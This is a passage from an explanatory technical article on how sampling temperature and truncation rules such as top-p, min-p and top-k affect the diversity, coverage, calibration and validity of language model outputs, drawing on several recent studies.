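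A recent experiment on product ideas is consistent with that last result and adds a comparison with people. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked 99 people for ten fitness product ideas each. They also ran 99 sessions with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, asking for one idea at a time and keeping the session's earlier ideas in the context. GPT-4o then sorted both sets of ideas by fitness goal, psychological need and product form, which have 28 categories in total and allow 810 combinations.

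| Source of 990 ideas | Categories | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| People | 28 | 209 |
| GPT-4o, t = 1 | 22 | 89 |
| GPT-4o, t = 1.5 | 23 | 97 |

The higher temperature closed about a fifteenth of the gap in combinations. At t = 2 the output was often incoherent or garbled, and Deng and colleagues could not sort it reliably. The useful range therefore ended between 1.5 and 2, before the model's ideas were nearly as varied as the human ones.

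Even the small gain is uncertain. When Deng and colleagues sorted the ideas from t = 1 in a separate run, they counted 23 categories instead of 22, so relabelling alone can produce a difference of one category. Two sorting models gave the same label 77 percent of the time. With 990 ideas, a few changed labels could account for several of the eight extra combinations.

GPT-4o produced many more kinds of idea at its ordinary temperature, t = 1, when Deng and colleagues gave each session a different persona, such as a retired politician or an ink chemist. They picked the personas at random from a public collection, and the number of combinations rose to 208. The model could therefore produce much of the missing variety at t = 1, but it needed a different context to do so. Raising the temperature flattens the distribution for the context the model already has, but does not change that context.

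Deng and colleagues could not repeat the temperature test on GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer reasoning model, because it has no temperature setting. Its ideas were less varied than GPT-4o's, with 19 categories and 68 combinations. GPT-5.5's answers were similarly concentrated when Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked it to name a random city in the world. Most of them were Valparaíso, in Chile.

### Molecules

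In *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 at temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5. They asked it for molecules that would be easy to synthesize, written in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule as a line of text. An output was valid if chemistry software could read it as a possible molecule, and successful if it also scored well enough for ease of synthesis.

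Validity and success held steady or improved slightly from t = 0.25 to t = 1, then declined noticeably at 1.25 and 1.5. At t = 1, 87 percent of the outputs were valid and 85 percent were successful. The slight improvement up to that point is unusual, since precision normally rises as the temperature falls, and it may be partly noise. Tao and colleagues generated 100 molecules in each of five runs, and validity at t = 1 had a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points between runs. It's also possible that some of the model's most probable strings were invalid, in which case a low temperature would have produced them more often.

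The scores for variety rose over a wider range of temperatures. Uniqueness, the share of valid molecules left after removing duplicates, rose quickly up to t = 1.25 and fell slightly at 1.5. Structural diversity, the average dissimilarity between two valid molecules, rose over almost the whole range. Tao and colleagues conclude that a moderate increase in temperature broadens exploration without reducing success. Their results support this up to t = 1, the default for many models, but above that the extra variety came with more failures.

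Both variety scores leave out the invalid molecules, so uniqueness can rise just because fewer valid ones remain. Suppose a model generates 100 outputs at each of two temperatures, and each valid output is equally likely to be any of the same 100 molecules. If 87 outputs are valid, about 58 of them will be different, so uniqueness is 67 percent. If only 50 are valid, about 40 will be different, and uniqueness is 79 percent. Uniqueness is 12 points higher in the second case, even though the model produced almost a third fewer different molecules.

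Multiplying validity by uniqueness removes this effect and gives about 55 different valid molecules per 100 outputs at t = 1. Calculating the same product at t = 1.25 would show whether the higher temperature produced more different valid molecules or only fewer duplicates among the valid ones.

### Coverage or only variety

Although all these experiments bear on diversity, they compare the output with different things:

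| Task | Basis of comparison | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | All correct equations | Coverage |
| Stories | Human stories | Coverage, estimated from samples |
| Programs | Tests of correctness | Problems solved in 100 attempts, after adding precision back |
| Digits and states | All valid answers | Validity, and evenness among valid answers |
| Product ideas, by category | Categories that people used | Coverage of very broad categories |
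| Product ideas, by combination | Other ideas from the same source | Variety |
| Molecules | Other valid molecules | Variety |

The product ideas appear twice because the human group used all 28 categories, so GPT-4o's count is also a share of what people covered. That share rose from 79 to 82 percent between t = 1 and t = 1.5. The count of combinations can't be read as a share in the same way, because some of the 97 that the model produced at t = 1.5 may not be among the 209 that people produced. Measuring coverage would require counting how many of the 209 human combinations the model also produced.

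For molecules, Tao and colleagues also measured novelty, the share of valid generated molecules that are not in a reference collection of known ones. Novelty is useful in drug discovery, where a known molecule may be of little interest, but it falls when a model reproduces known molecules, whereas recall rises. A model that reproduced exactly the reference collection would have perfect coverage of it and no novelty.

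Researchers can also check coverage in open-ended answers by comparing them with a matched human sample. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (France and Albinsson, 2026) does this to study how well models imitate consumers. In the study, 173 students gave word associations and completed sentences about five American cities, and six models did the same tasks at temperatures from 1.0 to 1.8. Each combination of settings produced about as many answers as the students gave. Human and model answers overlapped substantially in their broad topics but differed in style and in how their diversity arose. This finding pools all the models, prompts and temperatures, so it does not isolate the effect of a higher temperature.

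Of the scores that measure coverage, only the multiplication score rose clearly with temperature, and that was in a network trained to neglect particular digits. Any gain for stories was too small to distinguish from noise. Variety increased more consistently among outputs that passed a validity check, but a fixed number of samples yields fewer such outputs as the temperature rises.

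## When a higher temperature does widen coverage

Raising the temperature from t = 0.2 to t = 1 can widen coverage a great deal, but only by restoring the distribution that training produced, which the lower temperature had sharpened. A token that is 10 times as likely as another at t = 1 is 100,000 times as likely at t = 0.2, so the less likely token is almost never sampled.

In the simplified model with one uneven and one noisy position, the neglected tokens hold 10 percent of the probability at t = 1 and about one part in five million at t = 0.2. Recall at λ = 1 is 0.25 at t = 0.2 and 0.35 at t = 1, and it never exceeds 0.41 at higher temperatures. With ten noisy positions, nearly all of the gain comes before t = 1. An experiment that finds more coverage at t = 1 than at t = 0.2 therefore does not show whether coverage would also rise at t = 1.3. The same limit applies to the result for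 the Alpaca-tuned Llama, which seemed to solve more programming problems at t = 1 than at t = 0.5.

### Fitting the temperature to held-out data

Raising the temperature t above 1 makes sense if training left the model too sharp, and temperature scaling is a standard way to check. The method was studied on classifiers, which pick one label for each image or document. A classifier is calibrated if about 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with 80 percent confidence are right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that many modern networks were overconfident. Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing all the logits by a single number t, chosen to give the lowest log loss on held-out examples. The best t is above 1 if the model was overconfident and below 1 if it was underconfident. Dividing by t keeps the ranking of the labels the same, so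 accuracy doesn't change.

Guo and colleagues measured the improvement by sorting predictions into 15 bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving fuller bins more weight. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, temperature scaling cut this error from 16.53 to 1.26 percent. On text, the error fell only from 8.02 to 4.11 percent for newsgroup posts, and it rose slightly for Reuters news articles, where it was already just 0.85 percent.

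Suppose a model chooses between two answers, always gives its favourite a probability of 90 percent, and is right 70 percent of the time. Its odds should be 7 to 3 instead of 9 to 1, and a temperature of about 2.6 corrects them, because 9^(1/t) equals 7/3 at that t. At t = 1, the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is the average log loss if those probabilities were correct, is 0.33 nats, but the actual loss is 0.76. At the fitted temperature both are 0.61. Matching entropy to log loss in this way also calibrates whole texts.

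Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the fitted value of t to test whether a set of probabilities was calibrated. If the fitted value is clearly different from 1, the probabilities aren't calibrated. If it is above 1, the "probabilities vary too much", in Cox's words.

### Models that post-training made too sharp

Mattei and Loureiro note that language models are fairly well calibrated after their first stage of training, but that fine-tuning by reinforcement learning damages this calibration. This fits the training objectives. Log loss rewards a model for matching the frequencies in real text, while reinforcement learning rewards it for producing whatever scores best, even if it produces little else. A base model should therefore gain little from a temperature above 1, and a chat assistant may gain more.

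*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports a quick experiment on a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's preferences between answers supply the reward. The model looked badly miscalibrated at t = 1, but a single temperature of t = 2.5 largely fixed the problem on several separate evaluation tasks. The paper adds that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort a model in ways that no temperature could repair.

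A temperature of 2.5 would ruin ordinary text. In the earlier example with 20 acceptable tokens and a 1 percent leak, it would leave the acceptable tokens with less than 4 percent of the probability. Calibration tests often avoid this problem because they use multiple-choice questions. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, includes only the logits for A, B, C and D in the softmax. This excludes the tail of 100,000 tokens, so a higher temperature can correct the model's confidence without shifting probability to that tail. A temperature fitted on four options therefore doesn't indicate what temperature to use for writing a story.

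For longer answers, the evidence is less encouraging. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 steadily fell, which suggests that the model was becoming more reliable on fewer problems. The researchers also raised a trained model's temperature until its entropy matched that of its base model at t = 0.6. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

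If training had lowered the temperature by the same factor at every step, this test would have recovered the base model exactly. It didn't, so training must also have changed the ranking of some tokens or sharpened the distribution more in some contexts than in others. Raising the temperature can reverse only the part of the narrowing that comes from lost entropy.

### What one number cannot repair

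If a model ranks its answers wrongly, fitting a temperature can make it less confident but can't correct the ranking. Suppose that a model gives the wrong answer a probability of 90 percent on every question in a two-choice test. The log loss keeps falling as t rises, so the fit pushes t towards infinity, where each answer has a probability of 50 percent. A fitted temperature above 1 can therefore mean that a model gives too little probability to good options it has ranked correctly, or that it often ranks bad options above good ones. Coverage can improve much more in the first case.

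A single temperature also has to work for every context. Suppose the model that assigns 90 percent probability to its answers and is right 70 percent of the time is given a second, equally large set of questions, on which it also assigns 90 percent but is right 90 percent of the time. The best single temperature for both sets together is about 1.6, which lowers every 90 percent to 80 percent. The model is then still overconfident on the first set and is now underconfident on the second.

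Real models have this problem. Jin and colleagues report that a temperature fitted on one subject area often fails on another, and they propose changing the model's parameters instead. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, keep the model fixed but train a small add-on that predicts a separate temperature for each token, because RLHF distorts some predictions more than others. Their method improved calibration by 10 to 50 percent over earlier methods across three benchmarks. In principle, sampling could use such a method to raise the temperature only at the uneven positions and not at the noisy ones.

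### Many attempts and a checker

When a program can check the answers, wrong ones waste only computing time. Raising the temperature is then worthwhile if it makes a rare correct answer more common, even if most of the other answers get worse. The table gives invented success rates for a test in which half the problems are easy and half are hard.

| t | Easy, per attempt | Hard, per attempt | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
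|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 90% | 0.1% | 45.1% | 50.5% | 54.8% |
| 1.0 | 80% | 1% | 40.5% | 54.8% | 81.7% |
| 1.3 | 10% | 2% | 6.0% | 41.7% | 93.4% |

The best temperature is 0.6 for one attempt, 1.0 for ten and 1.3 for a hundred. At t = 1.3, 94 percent of the answers are wrong, but a hundred attempts are enough to solve every easy problem, so coverage depends on the hard ones, where the success rate doubles. Without a checker, someone would have to find the six correct answers in every hundred.

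For a single problem, the best temperature doesn't depend on k, since the temperature that maximizes the chance of success on one attempt also maximizes the chance of at least one success in a hundred. The best temperature in the table changes with k because k determines which problems matter. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that the first success comes right after k failures is p(1 − p)^k, which is largest when p is 1/(k + 1). Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, call this the Goldilocks effect, because much easier problems are already solved and much harder ones are still unlikely to be. By their calculation, the problems that matter at k = 100 have success rates between roughly 0.16 and 3 percent. The best temperature rises with k only if problems in that range have a higher best temperature than easy ones.

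Orly and colleagues measured how success rates change with temperature in Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-8B, Mistral 7B Instruct and GPT-OSS 20B, using programming problems, competition maths, and multiple-choice questions about what characters in a story believe. They typically drew 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, from 0.075 to 4.2. At t = 0 a model gives the same answer every time, so its success rate on a question is either 0 or 1. Raising the temperature can only lower a rate of 1, but a rate that starts at 0 almost always rises to a single peak and then falls towards zero. A higher temperature therefore widens coverage on questions the model gets wrong at t = 0, up to that peak.

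#### Spreading attempts over several temperatures

If the best temperature varies by question, it seems natural to sample at several. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) tried this with four Qwen3 models in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*. For each question, they drew 1,024 answers at every temperature from 0.1 to 1.2, in steps of 0.1, plus one answer at t = 0. They counted a question as solved if any answer was correct. The table compares these results with those from 1,024 answers at t = 0.6 alone. AIME is a maths contest for high-school students, LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, and Hi-ToM is the test about characters' beliefs.

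| Model | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0 → 66.7 | 73.3 → 80.0 | 97.0 → 97.8 | 32.6 → 40.0 | 93.0 → 95.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.0 → 73.3 | 66.7 → 76.7 | 95.5 → 98.5 | 36.0 → 40.0 | 83.0 → 92.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.7 → 50.0 | 43.3 → 50.0 | 92.5 → 95.5 | 29.7 → 35.4 | 37.0 → 55.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20.0 → 36.7 | 23.3 → 30.0 | 88.1 → 94.0 | 25.7 → 31.4 | 71.5 → 82.5 |

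The average gain is 7.3 percentage points, but the combined runs also used about 12 times as many answers. To check whether the extra attempts alone could explain the gain, Wu and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B 13,312 attempts at each AIME 2025 problem at a single temperature. This produced a few more correct final answers than 1,024 attempts did, but a second model that read the working judged them to be lucky guesses. Spreading the attempts over several temperatures gained 6.67 points, or two of the 30 problems. The control is sound, but it covers only one model on one small test. Some of the other gains may come from guessing, especially on Hi-ToM, where Wu and colleagues acknowledge that weak models sometimes succeed for spurious reasons.

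Wu and colleagues conclude that different temperatures solve different hard problems. In their main example, a question about how many zeros a trigonometric function has, Qwen3-4B succeeded twice in 1,024 attempts at t = 0.7 and never at t = 0.9. But if the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, a set of 1,024 attempts would still have about a one in seven chance of producing no successes. With dozens of problems and a dozen temperatures, luck will produce some differences like this. They also found no consistent link between a higher temperature and better reasoning, and the average share of correct answers hardly changed over the range they tested.

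Orly and colleagues ran the comparison that best separates the effect of mixing temperatures from the effect of tuning a single one. They computed the ideal way to divide k attempts among temperatures and compared it with an even spread and with single temperatures. The ideal mixture beat each fixed temperature by about 10 percent for at least some values of k, but most of that advantage disappeared when they let the single temperature change with k. The even spread, which Wu and colleagues used, did somewhat worse than a well-tuned single temperature. It is a reasonable choice for someone who can't tune, since some attempts always use a suitable temperature.

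Mixing temperatures adds so little because each attempt at one temperature leaves one fewer for another. Suppose two questions have their highest success rates at different temperatures, and neither can be solved at the other's best temperature. Splitting k attempts evenly between those two temperatures gives each question k/2 attempts at its best rate. Using a single temperature in between gives each question all k attempts at a lower rate. For hard questions, splitting works better only if the best rate is more than twice the rate in between. Orly and colleagues found that the useful temperature ranges of most equally hard questions overlap too much for splitting to work better, although the overlap shrinks slowly as questions get harder. In the invented example, the best mixture for ten attempts is three at t = 1 and seven at t = 1.3, which solves 57.7 percent of the problems, compared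 with 54.8 percent for t = 1 alone.

Coverage can still fall at very high temperatures. The models that Verine and colleagues tested solved fewer CodeContests problems at the top of the temperature range, even with a checker and 100 attempts per problem.

### Endless loops at low temperatures

A model can also lose coverage at low temperatures by never finishing its answer. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) asked 35 open-weight models questions about documents that filled 32,000, 128,000 or 200,000 tokens of context, and ran each model at four temperatures. Roig counted an answer as an endless loop if it hit the maximum output length. Loops were rare with the shortest documents but more common with longer ones.

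| Model and context length | t = 0 | t = 0.4 | t = 0.7 | t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128,000 | 14.05% | 10.64% | 6.34% | 2.05% |
| Qwen3 4B, 200,000 | 13.29% | 12.41% | 11.10% | 8.44% |
| GLM 4.6, 200,000 | 4.64% | 3.79% | 2.15% | 0.14% |
| GLM 4.7, 200,000 | 2.59% | 1.57% | 0.34% | 0.05% |

For GLM 4.7, the rate at t = 0 was about 48 times the rate at t = 1, mainly because the rate at t = 1 was so close to zero. The count may also include some answers that were just very long. Still, the rate fell with every increase in temperature for eight of the ten models that Roig lists as most affected, so the direction of the effect is hard to doubt. Greedy decoding was still the most accurate setting in 60 percent of the 90 combinations of model, context length and hardware, usually by a small margin.

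The obvious explanation for looping is that greedy decoding always takes the most probable continuation, so when that continuation is a repeat, the model repeats. The context then looks even more like text that repeats, which makes the model more confident in repeating again. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports this growing confidence in the outputs of models that write out long working before an answer. It also investigates why repetition becomes the most probable choice in the first place.

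One cause of looping at temperature 0 is that the model hasn't learned to recognize a useful step. Suppose that in the training text, the right next step follows 70 percent of the time and a return to the start follows 30 percent of the time. A model that can't tell the right step from four wrong ones splits the 70 percent evenly, giving each of the five 14 percent. Returning to the start is easy to learn and keeps its 30 percent, so it is the most probable action and greedy decoding takes it every time. This also explains why a small model can loop much more than the large model whose outputs it was trained on. On AIME problems at temperature 0, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 percent of its answers, and its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4 percent.

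Raising the temperature breaks the loop but doesn't change the 14 percent. Pipis and colleagues trained a small network on a maze-like task with five branches and compared it with a perfect learner. At t = 1, the network needed 67.4 steps on average, against 24.6 for the perfect learner, and it reached the goal 72 percent of the time. In a variant where the network had learned nearly the right probabilities, t = 1 removed the loops and the network's path lengths matched the perfect learner's. Both this study and Roig's compared open models only up to t = 1, which samples from the distribution that training produced, so they are evidence against excessive cooling but can't support going above t = 1.

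### When heating should help, and how to check

Raising the temperature t above 1 should widen coverage when the model's distribution is too concentrated at t = 1, when the model ranks the underused acceptable options above the unacceptable ones, and when the output is short enough, or the probability shifted to unacceptable options small enough, that errors don't cancel the gain. A checker that discards failures relaxes the last condition. Anyone with access to the model's logits can test all three conditions before changing a production setting.

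1. Collect held-out text from the target, such as human answers to the prompts in question. Run the model over it at t = 1 and record its log loss and the entropy of its prediction at each position.
2. Compare the averages. As with whole texts, a small rise in t lowers the log loss only if the log loss is larger than the entropy.
3. Find the t with the lowest loss, separately for each kind of prompt. If the values differ widely, no single temperature will suit all of them.
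4. Generate equal numbers of outputs at t = 1 and at the fitted value, and compare how much of the target each set covers.

In the simplified model, the fitted temperature is a good but slightly low estimate of the temperature at which recall peaks. With one noisy position, log loss is lowest at about t = 1.27 and recall peaks near 1.33. With ten, the values are about 1.04 and 1.07.

The fourth step is necessary because the first three use contexts that people wrote. Those steps can't show whether the model's output gets worse after its own mistakes, or whether the model ranks options badly rather than giving good ones too little probability. If coverage at the fitted temperature is no higher than at t = 1, the cause is probably compounding mistakes or bad ranking, and raising the temperature further will make the problem worse.

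When a program can check the answers, a simpler test is to choose t on practice problems, using the same number of attempts as in real use. Orly and colleagues found that the practice problems needn't closely match the real ones in difficulty. Even when they considerably distorted the mix of easy and hard problems, the chosen temperature usually scored less than 10 percent below the best achievable score. The number of attempts matters more, so a temperature tuned for pass@100 is likely to be a poor choice for someone who will read only one answer.

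## Raising the temperature and cutting off the tail

Heating does much of its damage by moving probability into the tail, so an obvious repair is to remove the tail before the draw. Software commonly offers three truncation rules for this:

- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p, also known as nucleus sampling, adds tokens in order of probability until their total reaches p.
- Min-p keeps every token that is at least a chosen fraction as probable as the top token.

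Each rule gives the dropped tokens a probability of zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. Here is a five-token distribution for "The cat slept on the", before and after raising the temperature.

| Token | t = 1 | t = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| sofa | 49% | 35% |
| bed | 25% | 25% |
| roof | 16% | 20% |
| floor | 9% | 15% |
| of | 1% | 5% |

With k at 4, p at 0.98 and the min-p fraction at 0.1, all three rules remove only "of", the one wrong word, at t = 1. Top-k keeps the four most likely tokens. Top-p adds 49, 25, 16 and 9 percent, and stops at 99 percent because that total exceeds 98. Min-p sets its threshold at a tenth of 49 percent, or 4.9 percent, so it keeps "floor" at 9 percent and removes "of" at 1 percent.

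### Heating first or cutting first

At t = 2, top-p and min-p let the wrong word, "of", back in. The first four tokens now add up to only 95 percent, so top-p adds "of" to reach its 98 percent threshold. Min-p's threshold falls to 3.5 percent, and "of" has risen to 5 percent, so min-p keeps it too. Top-k still keeps the same four tokens, because raising the temperature doesn't change the ranking.

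If the software cuts the tail before applying the temperature, all three rules drop "of", and the temperature only evens out the probabilities of the other four tokens, to 37, 26, 21 and 16 percent. With min-p, a threshold of f applied after the temperature keeps the same tokens as a threshold of f^t applied before it, because a temperature of t raises the ratio of each token's probability to the top token's to the power 1/t. At t = 2, for example, a threshold of 0.1 applied after the temperature is equivalent to 0.01 applied before it.

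The set of tokens that top-p keeps can change far more with temperature. In the noisy position from the earlier example, 20 acceptable tokens share 99 percent of the probability and 99,980 others share the rest. With p at 0.95, top-p keeps only the 20 acceptable tokens at t = 1. At t = 2 it keeps about 94,000 tokens, and validity is 13 percent, compared with 12 percent with no cutoff. Min-p at 0.1 still keeps only the 20 acceptable tokens at t = 2.

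In long fiction, Roush and colleagues found that top-p's set at p = 0.9 grew from 2 to about 90,000 tokens as the temperature rose, while min-p's set at 0.1 grew only from 1 to 14. They raised the temperature before cutting off the tail, which is the default order in the widely used programs Hugging Face Transformers, vLLM and SGLang. Because llama.cpp cuts off the tail first, the same two settings can produce readable text in one program and gibberish in another. When Roush and colleagues chose the tokens at t = 1 and then raised the temperature, min-p stopped collapsing at high temperatures.

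Cutting the tail before raising the temperature doesn't help top-k, because it keeps the same tokens in either order. Its weakness is that k is fixed, however many tokens are acceptable. Suppose only one token is acceptable at some step and has 99 percent of the probability, while the next 49 tokens share the other 1 percent evenly. With k at 50, top-k keeps all 50 tokens, and at t = 2 the 49 wrong ones together get 41 percent of the probability.

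The order also matters when the temperature is below 1. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) calculates that top-p at 0.9 normally leaves a single token only if that token has at least 90 percent of the probability. Applying a temperature of 0.7 first lowers this threshold to 82.3 percent, so the model gets stuck in repetition more easily.

At ordinary settings, the order of temperature scaling and truncation has little effect on accuracy. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) reversed the order for top-p and min-p at t = 0.7 and t = 1, and accuracy on two question sets changed by at most 4 points. The two orders are mathematically identical at t = 1, so any difference at that setting is noise.

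### Why cutting should work

Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, give a reason to expect a cutoff to help. They treat the model distribution at each step as a mixture:

Q(x) = (1 − s) P(x) + s U(x).

P is the target, U is close to uniform over the whole vocabulary, and s is a small share that can vary with the context. Training produces something like U because the log loss is very large when a word that was given almost no probability appears, so a model does better by giving every word a little. This added probability helps in scoring existing text but harms the writing of new text. On this view, a cutoff is meant to undo the smoothing by recovering the set of words that P allows.

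Hewitt and colleagues illustrate the harm with a much older kind of model, which predicts each word by counting which words followed the previous four in its training text. Without smoothing, the model produces locally coherent text. When they smoothed it by mixing in a uniform distribution, the text turned to nonsense as soon as the model drew a word outside its counts, because the resulting context never appeared in the training text.

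Under this mixture, top-p can also drop words that it should keep. If s is at most 20 percent and the vocabulary has 50,000 words, smoothing alone gives a word a probability of at most around 4 in a million, so a word with a probability of 4 percent must be one that P allows. After "Donald", GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 96 percent, so top-p at 0.95 drops every other word, even reasonable ones. Hewitt and colleagues propose η-sampling, which drops a word only if its probability is below both a fixed threshold and a second threshold that falls as the entropy of the step rises. People found the long documents it produced more plausible than those from top-p.

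The noisy position in the earlier simplified model is almost exactly this mixture. A perfect cutoff would remove the leak there and make raising the temperature safe. Recall at t = 2 would then be 0.62 instead of 0.12.

But the account relies on the strong assumption that all or nearly all good words rank above the bad ones. If U is exactly uniform, every impossible word has a probability of s divided by the vocabulary size and every possible word has more, so all the good words rank above all the bad ones and only the cutoff is left to choose. If U is close to uniform, only extremely rare good words can fall below bad ones. Hewitt and colleagues call the mixture an idealized assumption, and nothing in the training of a real model guarantees it.

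The theory of top-k doesn't supply the missing guarantee either. Noarov, Mallick and colleagues (2026) prove in *Foundations of Top-k Decoding For Language Models* that, for a broad family of divergences, keeping the most probable tokens is the best way to approximate a distribution with only a few tokens. For the Kullback-Leibler divergence, if R is the model distribution Q cut down to a set S and rescaled, then KL(R‖Q) = −log Q(S), which is smallest when S holds as much of Q's probability as possible. But the proof only concerns closeness to Q, and the set that best approximates Q can leave out much of P.

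### Good tokens at low ranks

Temperature changes the relative probabilities of tokens, and a cutoff changes how many can be sampled, but neither changes their ranking. If good and bad tokens are mixed together in the ranking, a cutoff that keeps a good token also keeps every bad token ranked above it.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues call a model order calibrated if every valid token is at least as probable as every invalid one. They tested for this as described earlier, by forcing a token, letting the model finish the text greedily and having a second model score the result. These are some of the tokens they forced after the opening "In", with their ranks in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's distribution.

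| Rank | Forced token | Overall score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2045 | 10 |
| 201 | Obsidian | 10 |
| 208 | eeded | 7 |
| 507 | ebriated | 10 |
| 508 | a Chinese word | 5 |
| 10,002 | Eco-Station | 10 |
| 23,606 | gone | 7 |
| 35,007 | Darth | 10 |
| 42,273 | cartoons | 10 |

"Darth" led to a story about a small droid in Darth Vader's castle who finds a glowing flower. A cutoff that keeps "Darth" must also keep 35,006 other tokens, including "gone" and the one that produced "Ineeded". As the cutoff moved from the top of the ranking down to rank 80,000, precision (the share of kept tokens that are valid) dropped sharply at first. Recall kept rising slowly even at very low ranks, because some valid tokens ranked that low.

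The labels are noisy enough to exaggerate this mixing. The scoring model agreed with human labels about 81 percent of the time, and with GPT-5.4 only 73 percent. Suppose a language model ranked 1,000 valid tokens perfectly above 79,000 invalid ones, and the scoring model wrongly passed 5 percent of the invalid ones. Nearly 4,000 false positives would be scattered through the tail, and a perfect cutoff at rank 1,000 would seem to have a recall of only 20 percent. The individual examples are still convincing, since anyone can read the story about the droid and see that it is fine, but it is much less certain how common such tokens are.

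Banayeeanzade and colleagues also repeated the test over three consecutive steps, trying 100 of the top 1,000 tokens at each step. They let the cutoff differ at every point and looked only at the best results any cutoff could achieve. The trade-off between precision and recall worsened with each step. Larger models did slightly better overall, but across nine model sizes from three families, the best recall at a precision of 0.8 stayed low and didn't rise steadily with size.

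### How the losses compound

A plain softmax gives every text a nonzero probability, so its recall by support is always 1. A cutoff gives some texts a probability of exactly zero, so recall by support can fall. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that it falls exponentially with the number of hard steps. At a hard step, any cutoff precise enough to be safe must discard a fixed share of the valid continuations.

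To make this exact, let u be minus the logarithm of the precision at a step, and let v be minus the logarithm of its recall, the share of valid continuations that remain reachable. A step is hard if keeping u at or below some small number η forces v to be at least ρ. Precision multiplies from step to step, so the values of u add up. If the whole text must be valid with probability 1 − δ, their total cannot exceed B = −log(1 − δ). Fewer than B/η steps can then have a u above η, and all the other hard steps lose at least ρ. With m hard steps,

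recall ≤ exp( −ρ (m − B/η) ),

as long as m is larger than B/η.

Suppose nine texts in ten must be valid, so B is 0.105. Let η be 0.01, which allows about 1 percent of the kept tokens to be invalid, and suppose a cutoff that strict always loses at least 10 percent of the valid continuations. At most ten steps can have a looser cutoff. In a text with 100 hard steps, at least 90 steps therefore lose at least 10 percent of their valid continuations, and less than 0.01 percent of the valid texts remain reachable.

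The theorem assumes that the software draws evenly from the tokens it keeps, as it would if it cut off the tail first and then raised the temperature without limit. At ordinary temperatures, an invalid token near the cutoff is usually much less likely than the tokens above it, so a looser cutoff does less harm than the theorem implies. The theorem also doesn't establish how many steps in a real text are hard, and the measurements behind it cover three steps at a time.

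For a more direct test, Banayeeanzade and colleagues used their labels to build an oracle sampler that drew only from valid tokens for the first two steps and then continued normally. They compared it with the usual sampling rules, trying many temperatures and cutoffs for each and taking the most diverse result with a validity of at least 0.8.

| Method | Embedding diversity (higher is more varied) | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) |
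|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Top-k | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Min-p | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Top-p | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| No cutoff | 0.25 | 0.86 |

An oracle that filtered perfectly for two steps beat every tuned cutoff, and adding top-p did not improve on temperature alone. Top-k did best of the ordinary rules, possibly because raising the temperature never enlarges the set of tokens it keeps. The gaps are uncertain, though. The embedding scores have reported spreads of 0.11 to 0.15, so the oracle's lead over top-k is only about half the spread, and the two score nearly the same on Self-BLEU. The oracle might have gained more if it had filtered for more than two steps.

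### When the ranking is right

Sometimes the model already ranks the valid tokens above the invalid ones. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested a second, weaker oracle when they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a random US state. The oracle was given the number of valid tokens at each step, but not which ones they were, and kept that many of the top-ranked tokens. Validity and diversity both reached 1. Because the cutoff removed every invalid token, raising the temperature could even out the states' probabilities without producing errors.

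The ordinary rules did worse because their cutoffs didn't reliably match the boundary between valid and invalid tokens, which moves from step to step. Dozens of tokens can begin the name of a state, but only four words can follow "New", and only one can follow "Rhode". Top-k sampling with k = 4 excludes most states at the first token, while k = 40 allows 39 wrong tokens after "Rhode". Top-p and min-p adapt their cutoffs to the shape of the distribution, but that shape doesn't reliably indicate where the valid tokens end.

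The weaker oracle also came close to perfect scores for random digits in several model families, but it fell short when the digits had to satisfy a condition on their sum. In that task some invalid digits must have ranked above valid ones, so no cutoff could have separated them. A better way of choosing the cutoff could therefore help with simple lists, but not with tasks where the ranking is wrong.

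### Top-p on stories

Verine and colleagues measured how top-p affects coverage of human stories in the WritingPrompts dataset, keeping the temperature at 1.

| Setting | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| No cutoff | 84.8% | 8.6% |
| p = 0.9 | 80.5% | 5.8% |
| p = 0.8 | 88.6% | 3.3% |
| p = 0.5 | 99.6% | 0.1% |
| p = 0.1 | 99.7% | 0.1% |

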